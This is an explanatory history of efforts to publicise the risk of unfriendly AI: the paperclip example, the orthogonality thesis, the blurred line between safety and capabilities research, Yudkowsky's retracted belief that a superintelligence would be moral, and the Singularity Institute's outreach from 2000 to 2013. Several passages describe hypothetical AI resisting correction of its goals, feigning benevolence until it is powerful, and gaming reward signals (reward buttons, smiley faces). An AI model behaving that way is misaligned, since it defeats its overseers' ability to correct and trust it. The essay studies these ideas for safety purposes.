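# Publicising the risk of unfriendly AI: recruiting abler researchers and the cost of early mistakes in framing

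## The problem, the argument for publicity and the worry about framing

"Unfriendly AI" is an older name for a powerful artificial intelligence whose goals conflict with human interests, whether or not it is hostile to people. From about 2000, a few people who feared such a system argued for publicising the danger, hoping that abler researchers and richer institutions than their own would work on preventing it. Others answered that a premature or badly framed warning might recruit people to the wrong problem, discredit the subject, or draw ambitious people into building the technology.

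"Friendly AI" was the early name both for AI designed to have good effects on people and for research into how to build it. Most researchers now use the term "alignment", which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend.

### A machine with the wrong goal

The early writers worried mostly about superintelligence. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defined this as an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The chess computer Deep Blue did not qualify because it was good at only one thing. Bostrom also excluded the scientific community, since nobody can hold a conversation with it in real time.

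The same paper gives a now familiar example in which a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goal system, and its top goal becomes making paperclips. Because it plans better than its makers and can invent technologies they cannot, it succeeds, turning first the earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. The programmers cannot repair it. A different goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so the machine will resist the change. Bostrom took some comfort from this reasoning because it also applies to good goals, which means that a superintelligence that starts out friendly has no reason to make itself hostile.

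The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit, did much of the early campaigning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded it in 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By 2010 its staff considered it too small to do all the necessary research, and it ran conferences and visiting fellowships to involve talented outsiders.

Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) attribute the danger to indifference, not malice, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short statement of the institute's case. They treat the "robot rebellion", in which machines come to resent their low status, as science fiction. People need scarce resources to stay alive, and a powerful machine may have other uses for those resources. The paperclip maker could take them without hating anyone, because its goal takes no account of people.

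One might try to deal with a resentful machine by treating it kindly or by leaving out the capacity for resentment, but neither remedy addresses indifference. Yudkowsky and colleagues also rejected adding a conscience to restrain a machine against its own preferences. They saw the task as finding, among all the minds people could build, one that prefers to be friendly. They warned that an unsafe machine might imitate benevolence until it was powerful enough to stop, so good behaviour early on would prove little.

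All this depends on the claim that a machine clever enough to remake the earth could still have a goal as pointless as making paperclips. Yudkowsky himself once expected a superintelligence to be moral. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the contrary view the orthogonality thesis, which holds, with some caveats, that how intelligent a mind is places almost no limit on what its ultimate goal might be.

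One response to such a danger is to forbid the technology. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, suggested global restrictions in 2000. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce because AI could do so much good and give such an advantage to whoever had it. They wanted people to work out how to build AI with stable, benevolent motives. That plan needed researchers, which is why so much of the later dispute is about recruitment.

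### Safety research and capabilities research

Safety research is work to make AI systems safe, and capabilities research is work to make them more powerful, but these definitions are hard to apply. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, explained the difficulty with three imaginary models. Model A is the starting point. Model B scores higher than A on some measure of safety but not on general ability, such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning and decision-making. Model C scores higher on both. A researcher who builds C can truthfully report progress on safety, but has also made a more intelligent system, and more intelligence can help or harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this side effect a capabilities externality.

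Their main example is training on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a system's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the system then trains to score well by those predictions. Training on preferences over ordinary tasks tends to produce a cleverer system, because that is one of the things people want. It still looks like safety research, because the system is learning what people want. Truthfulness has a similar problem. A model can become more truthful by becoming more honest, by estimating its own uncertainty better, or just by knowing more, and knowing more is simply a gain in capability.

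The researchers involved sometimes say this themselves. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from specialised human feedback, includes a questionnaire on its own risks. The researchers hoped to improve RLHF so that AI could help with tasks that are hard to specify, including alignment research, but they conceded that better models of human preference may lead to further capability gains and so bring the danger closer.

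So the same researcher can advance either safety or capabilities, often within a single project, and good motives don't determine which. Funders also start from a description of the work, and *Safetywashing* (2024) points out that researchers have a reason to present their work as safety to appeal to grantmakers, even when it mostly advances capabilities. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that even successful safety work could increase some risks, because techniques for precisely controlling an AI system's behaviour could make a takeover by the system less likely but deliberate misuse by its operators more likely.

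Hendrycks and Mazeika did not conclude that the two kinds of research are opposed, and they advised against describing them that way. They asked safety researchers to measure how far a method improves the safety goal and how far it also raises general ability. Their favourable example was anomaly detection, in which a system flags inputs unlike any it has processed before. More accurate image classifiers tend to detect anomalies better, but researchers have found ways to improve detection without improving accuracy.

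### The argument for publicity in five steps

The case for spreading the warning comes from many hands, and its parts are easier to argue about separately.

1. The people now working on the problem are few, and they are not the ablest available.
2. Abler people would work on it if they understood it.
3. Money and institutions would follow those people.
4. Most of the new effort would go into safety research.
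5. The message would reach the newcomers intact, so that they would work on the problem its authors had in mind.

Participants at a rationality workshop spent an evening putting numbers on a version of this argument, and one of them published the result as *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*. They assumed that a researcher drawn at random from the field has the insight that makes advanced AI possible, and that humanity survives if and only if that researcher takes safety seriously. They put the risk from AI at 10%. They guessed that a hundred good papers in the right journals would persuade 30% of researchers to take safety seriously, at $100,000 a paper, about the cost of a graduate student for a year. Each dollar then reduces the risk by 0.1 × 0.3 ÷ (100 × 100,000), or three in a billion. With 7 billion people alive, that makes 21 expected lives per dollar. The post gives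 "a little over two", apparently because of a misplaced decimal point, and the writer found even that smaller number suspiciously good.

A later version of the argument, on the blog Cold Takes, is that very few people yet understand many of the most important ideas about AI, so a little more awareness could snowball.

Each objection in the later dispute denies one of the five steps.

Yudkowsky doubted that too few researchers was the problem. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, a 2013 post, quotes him describing AI, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, as a matter of finding bright enough researchers, bringing them together, and not demanding a progress report every two years. Elsewhere he wrote that science scales "ludicrously poorly" as it adds scientists. On that view, a small group of the right people has little need of more researchers, and the first step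 of the argument for publicity fails. The post replies that people give lone geniuses too much credit. Einstein supplied early theory for the atom bomb, but the Manhattan Project needed more than 100,000 people to build one. In a 2013 conversation that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published, the institute's side described the community it wanted as "people who do research work", as opposed to people who would influence someone else.

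The second step assumes that people who understand the risk will work on it. The mathematician John Baez is a partial counterexample. He interviewed Yudkowsky at length and heard the case for AI risk directly. In the forum thread *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*, Baez wrote that the interview had helped turn him away from environmentalism in the customary sense. But he also wrote that he might prefer a high chance of doing a little good to a tiny chance of doing enormous good, and that after forty years of getting good at mathematics he wanted his next project to use it. In *What To Do*, he discussed the argument that he would count for more in a less crowded field because millions of bright people were already working on the environment, and said he had been thinking about it a lot. Another participant in the interview thread had written to a number of well-known people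 about AI risk and reported that most accepted the arguments and carried on as before.

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, offered evidence on the other side in the comments on *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*. He argued that technical problems attract the ablest young people, who sometimes turn to strategy once they are engaged. His example was Paul Christiano, a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad who had co-written a paper on quantum money before he was 20. Christiano came because he found a puzzle about cryptographic boxes for AI stimulating, and then spent more than 200 hours talking with the researcher Carl Shulman. The argument for publicity depends on recruiting people like him, though the puzzle seems to have done more than the warning to attract him at first.

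A commenter on *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* observed that universities have far more clever people than the institute ever would, and already have a network for paying them to think about what interests them, so the funds would be there if those people were convinced. Another commenter objected that the editors of prestigious machine learning and computer science journals regard their subjects as narrow ones that exclude philosophy and futurism. Donors worried that their money might only pay for movement-building without real progress, which is the question in the title of the thread *How do I know that supporting SI doesn't end up merely funding ...*. A participant there acknowledged the hope that smarter people would make the discoveries, but said that for this to happen the institute would need a dramatically better idea of which research to fund than every other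 group able to do or pay for it.

The fourth step, that most of the new effort goes to safety, has drawn the sharpest replies. Yudkowsky, in the first comment on the workshop's model, called its treatment of concern an obvious basic inaccuracy. He argued that a researcher who could have built a dangerous AI does not become able to build a safe one by worrying about it. It is also easier to feel concerned than to abandon an exciting idea and start again, and if a researcher did give up, the next in line would simply take over. A commenter replied that this missed the main benefit, which was getting mainstream researchers to work on Friendly AI itself.

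Worse, the warning could add to the danger. Participants in *On Raising Awareness* feared attracting people who would never work on alignment and would only shorten the time to superhuman AI, and they had no good way to filter such people out. Bostrom even ended his 2003 warning with a case for speed, arguing that a superintelligence could protect humanity from other threats, such as war with advanced nanotechnology, and that the overall risk therefore seemed lowest if people built one "with great care, as soon as possible". Safety work has also come under suspicion. In *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, a community builder listed RLHF research first among things that might have had a negative effect on the world.

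### Framing

The fifth step concerns framing, the choice of words, examples and assumptions through which people first meet a problem. The Baez interviews are a small example. They presented AI and environmentalism as rival uses of a talented person's time, which a reader of *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)* thought was "just about the worst framing possible" for public relations. The same thread contains an alternative, "pollution with brains", which describes the same danger but lets environmentalists see work on it as an extension of their cause instead of a reason to give it up.

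Other framings change the problem. Someone who thinks the danger is a robot rebellion will look for ways to keep machines docile, and may do good work that doesn't address the paperclip case. Bostrom thought anthropomorphism was an especially rich source of misconceptions about superintelligence. The accurate version also takes longer to explain. A listener has to accept that a machine could out-plan humanity, that greater intelligence would not correct its goals, that it could kill people merely because it was indifferent to them, and that it would resist attempts to fix it. Inferential distance is the number of unfamiliar steps like these between a listener and the conclusion. Someone retelling the argument can replace any step with something more familiar, such as a robot with a grudge, and the idea then loses fidelity, meaning that less of its original content survives.

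Such errors matter most in field-building, the effort to bring more people, money and institutions to a problem. The first recruits to a field choose its questions, write its introductions and train the people who come next, so they can pass on a misunderstanding. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe how early datasets and benchmarks set precedents and draw large numbers of researchers towards particular goals. They also cite an estimate that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. That estimate is from a 1984 report on acquiring aircraft, so it applies to a field's ideas only by analogy.

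People who stay outside the field may be even harder to reach a second time. A researcher who has heard a weak version of the argument and dismissed it may resist the strong version later, an effect called idea inoculation. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that safety work should begin early because early choices persist. Someone more worried about framing could conclude from the same premise that it is better to say nothing until the wording is right.

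## The belief that a superintelligence would be moral, and its retraction, 1996 to 2004

Yudkowsky urged people to build superintelligence before he warned anyone about it. At 17, Yudkowsky (1996) announced two web pages in *Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, a message to a mailing list for transhumanists, who hope to improve on human nature with technology. One of the pages gave an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He used "the Singularity" to mean the technological creation of a smarter-than-human mind. Over the next few years he argued that such a mind would discover what was right and then do it. Anyone he persuaded then would have set out to build a superintelligence, with little reason to worry about making it safe.

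### The argument of 1996 to 1999

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky (2008) reconstructed the argument as he made it in 1997. He warned that he was working from memory and found his old writings too painful to reread, but pages and messages from 1998 and 1999 contain most of the same steps.

If nothing is worth pursuing, no choice is better than any other, so building a superintelligence can't be a mistake. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) gave a "moderate probability" to a future in which a superintelligence becomes certain that all goals have zero value and stops acting. Under "Result" he wrote "Who cares?", because he thought the possibility should not affect any decision about where to put one's effort.

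Yudkowsky (1999), in *FAQ Additions (Posthuman mind control)*, applied the same reasoning to an AI that starts with no goals at all. In simpler notation than his, let p be the unknown probability that some goal has value, and let V(a) be the good that action a does if so. With probability 1 − p, every action is worth zero. To choose between actions a and b, the AI compares

p × V(a) + (1 − p) × 0 with p × V(b) + (1 − p) × 0.

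If the AI assigns any nonzero probability to something having value, the size of that probability doesn't affect which action ranks highest. The AI can therefore act as if something has value, even if it thinks this unlikely.

A superintelligence still has to find out what has value. Philosophers had argued about that for 2,500 years without settling it, so Yudkowsky supposed that the problem was too hard for humans and needed a superintelligence, which he was confident would solve it. In *Stability of goals*, Yudkowsky (1999) described some goals as "true", meaning that they are facts about the universe whether or not anyone is looking. He wrote that any rational system would arrive at those goals, just as it would arrive at the speed of light.

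The hurry to build AI came from a separate fear. In *Purpose of AIs*, Yudkowsky (1999) wanted AI to end human history "before it gets ugly", and gave war with nanotechnology as his example.

Yudkowsky had answers to the obvious objections. If someone objected that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity, he argued that either this would be right, and there was nothing to object to, or there was no such thing as right, and the objector had no grounds for saying that people shouldn't build it. Another objection, usually credited to David Hume, is that an "ought" can only come from another "ought". Yudkowsky thought the same reasoning would imply that a cause can only come from another cause, and therefore that nothing exists. He decided that morality, existence and conscious experience were probably linked mysteries that would take new physics to explain, which he saw as another reason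 to leave them to a superintelligence.

### Why the argument fails

The reply about extinction leaves out the possibility that wiping out humanity would be wrong and the superintelligence would do it anyway. Yudkowsky had excluded this without noticing. In 2008 he explained that he had thought of "should" as a pure essence of compellingness, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would be compelled to do it.

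His own comparison with the speed of light shows why a mind could know what is right without acting on it. A navigator can use the speed of light to plot a better course, but not to decide where to go. Similarly, a superintelligence could know every moral truth and use that knowledge mainly to predict when people would object.

The cancelling step also has little to do with whether life is meaningless, because it removes any case in which all outcomes are equally good. As Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008, it works just as well if everything has a value of 100 instead of zero. Even if no goal has objective value, people still have preferences. Parents want their children to live, and they lose something if a superintelligence kills them.

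Bostrom was already challenging Yudkowsky on the mailing list in February 1999. Yudkowsky suspected that superintelligences wouldn't have goals at all, since he took goals to be an accident of how human minds work. Bostrom (1999), in *Posthuman mind control*, replied that intelligent behaviour means purposeful action, so an agent needs goals to behave intelligently, though it doesn't need emotions. He imagined a shrewd military commander who feels nothing but still knows that he wants to defeat the enemy.

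Yudkowsky objected that people change their deepest values all the time, for example when they change religion. Bostrom argued in the same thread that professed values are often more like official policies than real motives, since otherwise everybody would be willing to suffer torment and death for them. He thought real fundamental values can change too, as they may at puberty, but that people don't reason their way into the change. Yudkowsky said that his own fundamental values had changed from serving humanity to bringing about a Singularity, and then to "do what is right". Bostrom thought "do what is right" was almost empty, like an instruction to do whatever is best. When Yudkowsky said he didn't intend to let selfish, badly programmed machines of less than human intelligence wipe humanity out, Bostrom asked whether he would say the same of machines above human intelligence, and said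 that he himself didn't want to be killed by those either.

Two days later Bostrom described a toy robot that makes the disagreement more precise. RatioBot lives in a small two-dimensional world on a computer screen. One part of it is a long list of possible states of that world, each with a number for its value. The other part simulates every sequence of moves the robot could make, ten moves ahead, and picks the one that leads to the highest-valued state. This planner works the same way whatever the numbers are, so if a programmer shuffles them, RatioBot will pursue a different state with the same skill.

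One can imagine the same change in any mind that acts on a value, and so describe an equally able mind that doesn't act on it. This is the orthogonality thesis, the general reply to the 1997 argument. It has minor exceptions, since a very simple mind can't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind whose goal is to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis only describes which minds are possible. It removes the guarantee that a superintelligence will be good, but whether the first one is good depends on how its builders give it goals.

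Bostrom was hopeful about that in 1999. He suggested respect for human rights as a fundamental value, and thought programmers could easily avoid unintended consequences by making a superintelligence want to interpret its values as its creators meant them. But somebody would still have to work out how to instil that desire, which is itself a goal.

Yudkowsky thought it could be dangerous for programmers to impose goals on an AI at the start. He expected an AI that reasons about its goals to form new ones, and he worried that it would go insane if these conflicted with the imposed ones. He preferred to explain benefits and dangers to the AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec had written that every nuance of a robot's motivation is a design choice, and Yudkowsky commented that Moravec probably wouldn't have taken any precautions. A recruit who accepted Yudkowsky's view would have regarded some of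 what researchers now call alignment as dangerous.

### What the Singularity Institute was for

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed the organisation that became the Singularity Institute. It would build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but repeatedly redesigns itself, using each gain in intelligence to make further improvements, until it is far smarter than people. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, before nanotechnology arrived. He doubted that a private team could work that fast, so the institute would release open-source AI tools that made software cheaper to write. Companies would build an industry on these tools, and the project would draw on the industry's programmers and computing power.

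In his section on publicity, he hoped to reach rich supporters in Silicon Valley, open-source programmers who believed in seed AI, and chief executives attracted by its glamour. He wanted supercomputer vendors either to believe in the project or to overlook it when the time came to run the final program. He wanted politicians to stay out of it, and hoped that "citadels of technophobia" would be worrying about something else. He didn't expect the project to escape attention for long, because somebody was bound to spread the idea, and he wanted favourable versions of it to get out first. He thought that about $10 million would let the institute pay for at least one evangelist and one or two people to write articles and papers, and that with $100 million or more it could attempt "mass evangelism".

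The plan treats caution mainly as an obstacle. Yudkowsky wanted supporters to be ready to oppose regulation of AI, or evade it if it passed, and thought the project might have to move to Australia or China. His "nightmare scenario" was a board of donors who lose their nerve when the seed AI is almost ready to run. They might meddle with the design and demand "unworkable Asimov Laws", named after Isaac Asimov's fictional rules against robots harming people. He wanted board members mature enough for the "headlong rush for Singularity".

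Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. He later called much of the plan obsolete in a note he added to it, but the changes he listed were about method. A private research team would now design the seed AI, perhaps with fewer resources, and might not need an industry around it.

Friendliness was among the institute's official aims. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a secondary source, the mission on the institute's tax forms for 2000 to 2006 was "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* (2001), Yudkowsky reported that the institute was starting to evangelise Friendly AI to other AI projects, but he said its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity". A blog post from April 2004, *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*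 (2004), quotes the institute's description of itself as a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity".

Later accounts describe the institute's aims more mildly. By 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues gave its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, writing about a grant to MIRI, described the mission in 2000 as helping humanity "prepare". That is hard to reconcile with a plan that had a target date and a budget for building AI. The founders set out to hasten AI, and they expected it to be good for people.

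If the institute's publicity had attracted the abler people and richer donors it hoped for, it would have used their work and money for capabilities research. But little came of it. The institute launched Flare, a programming language for AI, in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. In April 2003 Yudkowsky was still looking for an executive director and bright programmers. The first framing seems to have done little direct damage, largely because so few people acted on it.

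### The retraction

The change of mind took several years. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) no longer assumed that a superintelligence would be moral. He called for a deliberately designed goal system, and wrote that the consequences of failure could be as large as those of success. He argued that the design couldn't depend on the AI being unintelligent or holding false beliefs, because it might soon become far more intelligent than its makers. He also thought it safest to assume that nobody could restrain it by force.

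Much of the old confidence remained. Yudkowsky's ideal was an AI that does the friendly thing even if all its programmers have misunderstood what that is. He also discussed a standard objection, in which an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in mathematics, turns the solar system into computing equipment. He replied that everyone who hears the story judges this to be unfriendly, and that an AI able to understand that judgement fully might need no compromises in its design. But the AI would also have to care about the judgement, and the goal system was meant to ensure that it did. The book's contents page puts a minus sign beside regulation and giving up the technology, and a plus sign beside "selective support".

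Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates the real break to late 2002, when he worked out what his 1997 proposals would have done. He concluded that, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have killed him along with everyone else. He didn't let himself say that he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have been too flattering. He also took no comfort from never having had code to run, since he had fully intended to write it.

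He also explained why he hadn't stopped in 2001, when he already knew about the problem of Friendly AI. He had grown up treasuring technology and had never really believed that the future could go wrong. Even after he accepted that nanotechnology might destroy humanity, he thought of the Singularity as something too smart to be corrupted or lost. He also didn't want to admit that he wasn't ready to write code, because people in his field admired anyone who was. He used to argue that a project that slowed down for safety would lose to careless ones, but his new rule was to go no further until he knew it was safe. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, replied that anyone who solved friendliness first would probably lose the race.

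This is Yudkowsky's own account, written about six years later, but it fits what he published in between. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he wrote that the hard part of Friendly AI was designing a stable goal that "doesn't automatically wipe out the human species". For example, an AI that works for presses of a reward button might fill the solar system with ever-larger representations of its own reward. In 2000 he had been planning how to get a supercomputer, but by 2004 he thought that more computing power would make it easier to destroy humanity by accident and would not help at all with Friendly AI.

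The paper also proposed a goal for a superintelligence, based on what Yudkowsky called volition. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred chose A, but in a good sense he wants B, and this is his volition. Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence should work out the volition of humanity as a whole: what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It should act only where these wishes agree, and should require more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. If the wishes were too confused to work out, the young AI should call a programmer, wait or shut itself down rather than guess.

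In 1999 Yudkowsky thought the right goal was a fact about the universe that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover, but in 2004 he thought it was a fact about people, which a machine would look for only if its programmers succeeded in making it do so. He still hoped to launch a superintelligence before anyone else did, and just a few weeks earlier the institute had been advertising itself as devoted to creating the Singularity. Anyone who came to the institute through that description would have learned little about his change of mind.

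In 2008 he harshly criticised his younger self, who had been good at finding flaws in other people's arguments but had never checked his own in the same way. He had also declined to define "intelligence" or "morality", on the grounds that earlier writers had used definitions to avoid the real questions, and had excused the vagueness because he thought there was no time to lose.

### Related early mistakes

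The moral argument was one of several ways people misjudged what a superintelligence would do. *Creating Friendly AI* opens with the stories people tell about AIs as enemies, allies or comrades, and traces them to human social instincts. People retaliate and look after themselves because evolution favoured ancestors who did. A machine without that history would have no such motives unless somebody built them in or they served another goal. The 1997 argument also attributed a human trait to machines, though a more flattering one. People who conclude that they ought to do something often feel some pull to do it, and Yudkowsky had assumed that any mind would feel the same. He also went too far in trying to avoid this mistake when he dismissed goals themselves as a human peculiarity.

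Yudkowsky later coined the term "giant cheesecake fallacy" for inferring what an AI will do from what it could do. An example is the argument that because a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. This leaves out whether the superintelligence would have any motive to bake them. Optimists make the same mistake when they assume that a machine able to cure every disease will do so, and pessimists when they assume that a machine able to exterminate humanity will. It is also a mistake to assume that a superintelligence will do what is right because it could discover what is right.

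Films made the danger harder to discuss. One of Yudkowsky's examples of an "Evil Hollywood AI" is Skynet, the computer that makes war on humanity in the Terminator films. He agreed that such a machine is unfriendly, but it is very different from an AI that makes paperclips and is indifferent to people. Viewers who find the film implausible may wrongly think they have ruled out the real danger too. Yudkowsky came close to this mistake in 2000, when he attributed some of the likely hostility to the Singularity to reflexes people had learned from *Star Trek*.

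Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, saw that someone had to give the machine its values. In 2001 he proposed training a simple machine to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then using it to reward a much more powerful machine for making people happy. Yudkowsky objected that the powerful machine would learn to do whatever set off the recogniser, and so might cover the solar system in tiny smiley faces.

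He compared this to an old story about researchers who trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did very well, but the researchers then discovered that they had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so it had learned to recognise the weather. The story may not be true, and Yudkowsky couldn't find a first-hand report of it, but this kind of failure is familiar.

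Hibbard replied that the comparison didn't apply to reinforcement learning in general. He had also changed his proposal in 2004, so that people's expressions of agreement would train the machine to recognise happiness, and the happiness it recognised would train its actions. This is fairly close to the training on human preferences now known as RLHF. The change is an improvement because people can correct a machine that mistakes a smiley face for a happy person, but only if they are in a position to object and the machine hasn't learned to produce the expressions of agreement itself.

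### Whether intelligence could still lead to morality

Some philosophers still think that a superintelligence might tend to be moral, and they have better arguments than Yudkowsky had in 1997. Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, isn't enough to support this, because a paperclip maker could know these truths and ignore them. The conclusion needs a further claim, which philosophers associate with Immanuel Kant, that reason itself leads an agent to act morally. The forum summary *David Chalmers' "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis"* explains that if Kant was right and Hume was wrong, people will have less control over the values of a superintelligent machine, but the more rational it is, the better its values will be.

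Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to reach a similar conclusion without relying on Kant, starting mostly from premises that Bostrom accepts. He argues that nobody can write out a complicated goal in full beforehand, and that even "maximise paperclips" is complicated. It leaves open whether staples count, and whether a paperclip still counts if it is 20 nanometres long or there is no paper left for it to clip. RatioBot could have a complete list of values because its world was a computer screen, but a superintelligence in the real world would have to learn what its goal was.

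But learning needs some standard of correctness. If the machine corrects its final goal by a deeper standard, that standard was its final goal all along, and if it has no such standard, it is just changing its goal at random. Petersen tries to solve this problem with coherence. A person with a vague aim can make it more definite by fitting it together with everything else they believe and want. Petersen argues that coherence can guide this process but is too formal to count as a goal itself.

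Coherence also has to extend through time. Petersen borrows the case of Hortense, who cares about her pain except when it falls on a future Tuesday. She books agonising operations for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic, but she knows she will be horrified when the day comes, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. She is working against her future self, which Petersen thinks a coherent planner would treat as a partner.

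It is unclear where a program's self ends, because a program can copy itself, merge memories with another program or rewrite most of its own code. A coherent planner will therefore care less about which machine is "it" than about whether later machines carry on its goals. Petersen then applies the same reasoning to the machine's past. The paperclip maker will see that its designers built it to pursue some goal of theirs, just as it builds its successors to pursue its own, and it will ask why they wanted paperclips. They wanted to hold paper together, and they have to be alive to do that. If the designer was a mad scientist bent on revenge, the machine will see that her goals also grew out of other people's. It ends up trying to reconcile everyone's goals to settle its own, and Petersen thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is. He notes that this is close to coherent extrapolated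 volition.

The argument is weakest in its step back to the designers. A machine can understand what its makers wanted without wanting it, just as grown children can understand their parents' plans for them without sharing them. Its reasons for protecting its own goals in future don't obviously give it a reason to restore goals that somebody else had in the past. Petersen answers that while the machine is still working out what its goal is, there is no sharp line between its own goals and other people's. That may be so, but then the argument depends on the machine settling its goal by this kind of reasoning, and training might leave it with a definite goal that it never reasoned about.

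Coherence may also be too weak a requirement. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's view that there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. Bostrom responds to such cases by arguing that an agent may fall short of full rationality, if that requires responding to moral reasons, but still be superb at prediction and planning, and just as dangerous to people. Petersen answers that when a goal is complicated, choosing the means can't be clearly separated from working out the end, so skill at planning may bring some skill at choosing ends.

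He admits that his argument might not apply to a simple goal. If someone specified a paperclip exactly, by alloy, shape and size, a superintelligence might maximise the number of such paperclips without having to learn what they were for. In that case, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He thinks that is high enough to affect how much money philanthropists should divert from feeding people to AI safety, and he sees delaying a friendly superintelligence as a drawback of too much caution. He still recommends treading very carefully because, by his estimate, intelligence alone probably won't make a machine ethical.

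## The Singularity Institute's outreach and its first critics, 2000 to 2013

After Yudkowsky's change of mind, the institute needed different recruits, mostly mathematicians, who could work out how to build a Friendly AI before anyone else built an unfriendly one. It had very few of them and not much money. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave it $100,000 in February 2006, but for about six years after that it still put more effort into finding supporters than into research.

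In February 2011 the staff described their work to Holden Karnofsky, a co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. According to the notes Karnofsky (2011) published, the institute spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. The staff listed "evangelism" as one category of their activities, which meant interesting more people in the subject so that the institute could one day assemble a team to build Friendly AI. They thought the project could cost several million dollars a year.

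### Conferences, blogs and fellowships

In 2006 the institute founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Technologists, futurists and entrepreneurs came to hear about emerging technologies in general, and also learned the basics of AI risk. The institute hoped to find donors and useful contacts among them.

In *SIAI* (2011), named after the institute's initials at the time, an outsider reviewed the institute's tax filings. The 2007 Summit cost $101,577. The institute began charging for registration and accepting sponsors in 2008, and by 2010 the event made a small surplus. The 2009 Summit was bigger than the 2008 one, and the reviewer had heard that 2010's was the biggest so far. Recordings reached hundreds of thousands of people online. The reviewer reasoned that because the Summit now covered its costs, any donor or researcher it brought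 in was effectively free.

The reviewer also thought that a large audience was useful even if hardly anyone in it ever did research. Yudkowsky had graded ideas about the future by "shock level", roughly how far they go beyond what the listener is used to. An idea one level up produces enthusiasm, and one four levels up "can get you burned at the stake". The reviewer thought press coverage of the Summit would make the ideas more familiar, and experts who had kept away for fear of ridicule might then start to work on them.

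Muehlhauser, who took over the institute in 2011, later said the Summit had brought in Tomer Kagan, a donor who joined the board, and the philosopher David Chalmers. A commenter on *Brainstorming additional AI risk reduction ideas* added that key figures in the AI companies DeepMind and Vicarious had spoken there and that Thiel's group had invested in both companies. Karnofsky planned to attend in 2010. In a post for GiveWell (2010), he called the risks and benefits of AI enormous and regretted that so many people laughed off the discussion, but he didn't think the institute was a good use of a donor's money.

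People could enjoy the Summit without accepting the institute's argument, and the Summit's co-founders, Thiel and Kurzweil, may have been among them. After watching them speak, Karnofsky had the impression that Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, and that Kurzweil expected safety to come from transparency and strong institutions more than from any theory of Friendly AI. High attendance was therefore weak evidence that the institute had convinced people of the risk.

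Yudkowsky's blogging was for clever people willing to read a great deal. From 2006 to 2009 he posted almost daily on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that later became Hanson's own, and in 2009 his posts became the starting material for a new group blog, LessWrong. The posts, known to readers as the Sequences, cover cognitive biases, language, quantum mechanics, morality and AI, but their main subject is how to think. Yudkowsky believed that nobody could learn to build a superintelligence by trial and error, because the first serious mistake might leave no chance to try again. Researchers would have to foresee that mistake, and they couldn't if they made ordinary errors of reasoning. Anyone who finished the Sequences had also followed many of the steps that led to the institute's conclusions.

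The blogs probably cost little beyond Yudkowsky's salary, which was about $80,000 in 2011. They attracted readers and also led to some research, as a 2009 discussion of decision theory grew into a workshop and then a mailing list. Yudkowsky also wrote a long fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Muehlhauser considered surprisingly good at getting the attention of mathematicians and computer scientists.

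The Visiting Fellows programme, which began in 2009, brought students in subjects related to AI to live and work with the staff for a few months. By early 2011 it cost about $15,000 a month. Most fellows got only room and board, and the staff told Karnofsky that the programme had almost paid for itself in donations. The institute's list of papers and talks for 2009 includes work by both staff and visitors. Of its ten entries, four were talks at the institute's own Summit, and only one describes its author as a Visiting Fellow.

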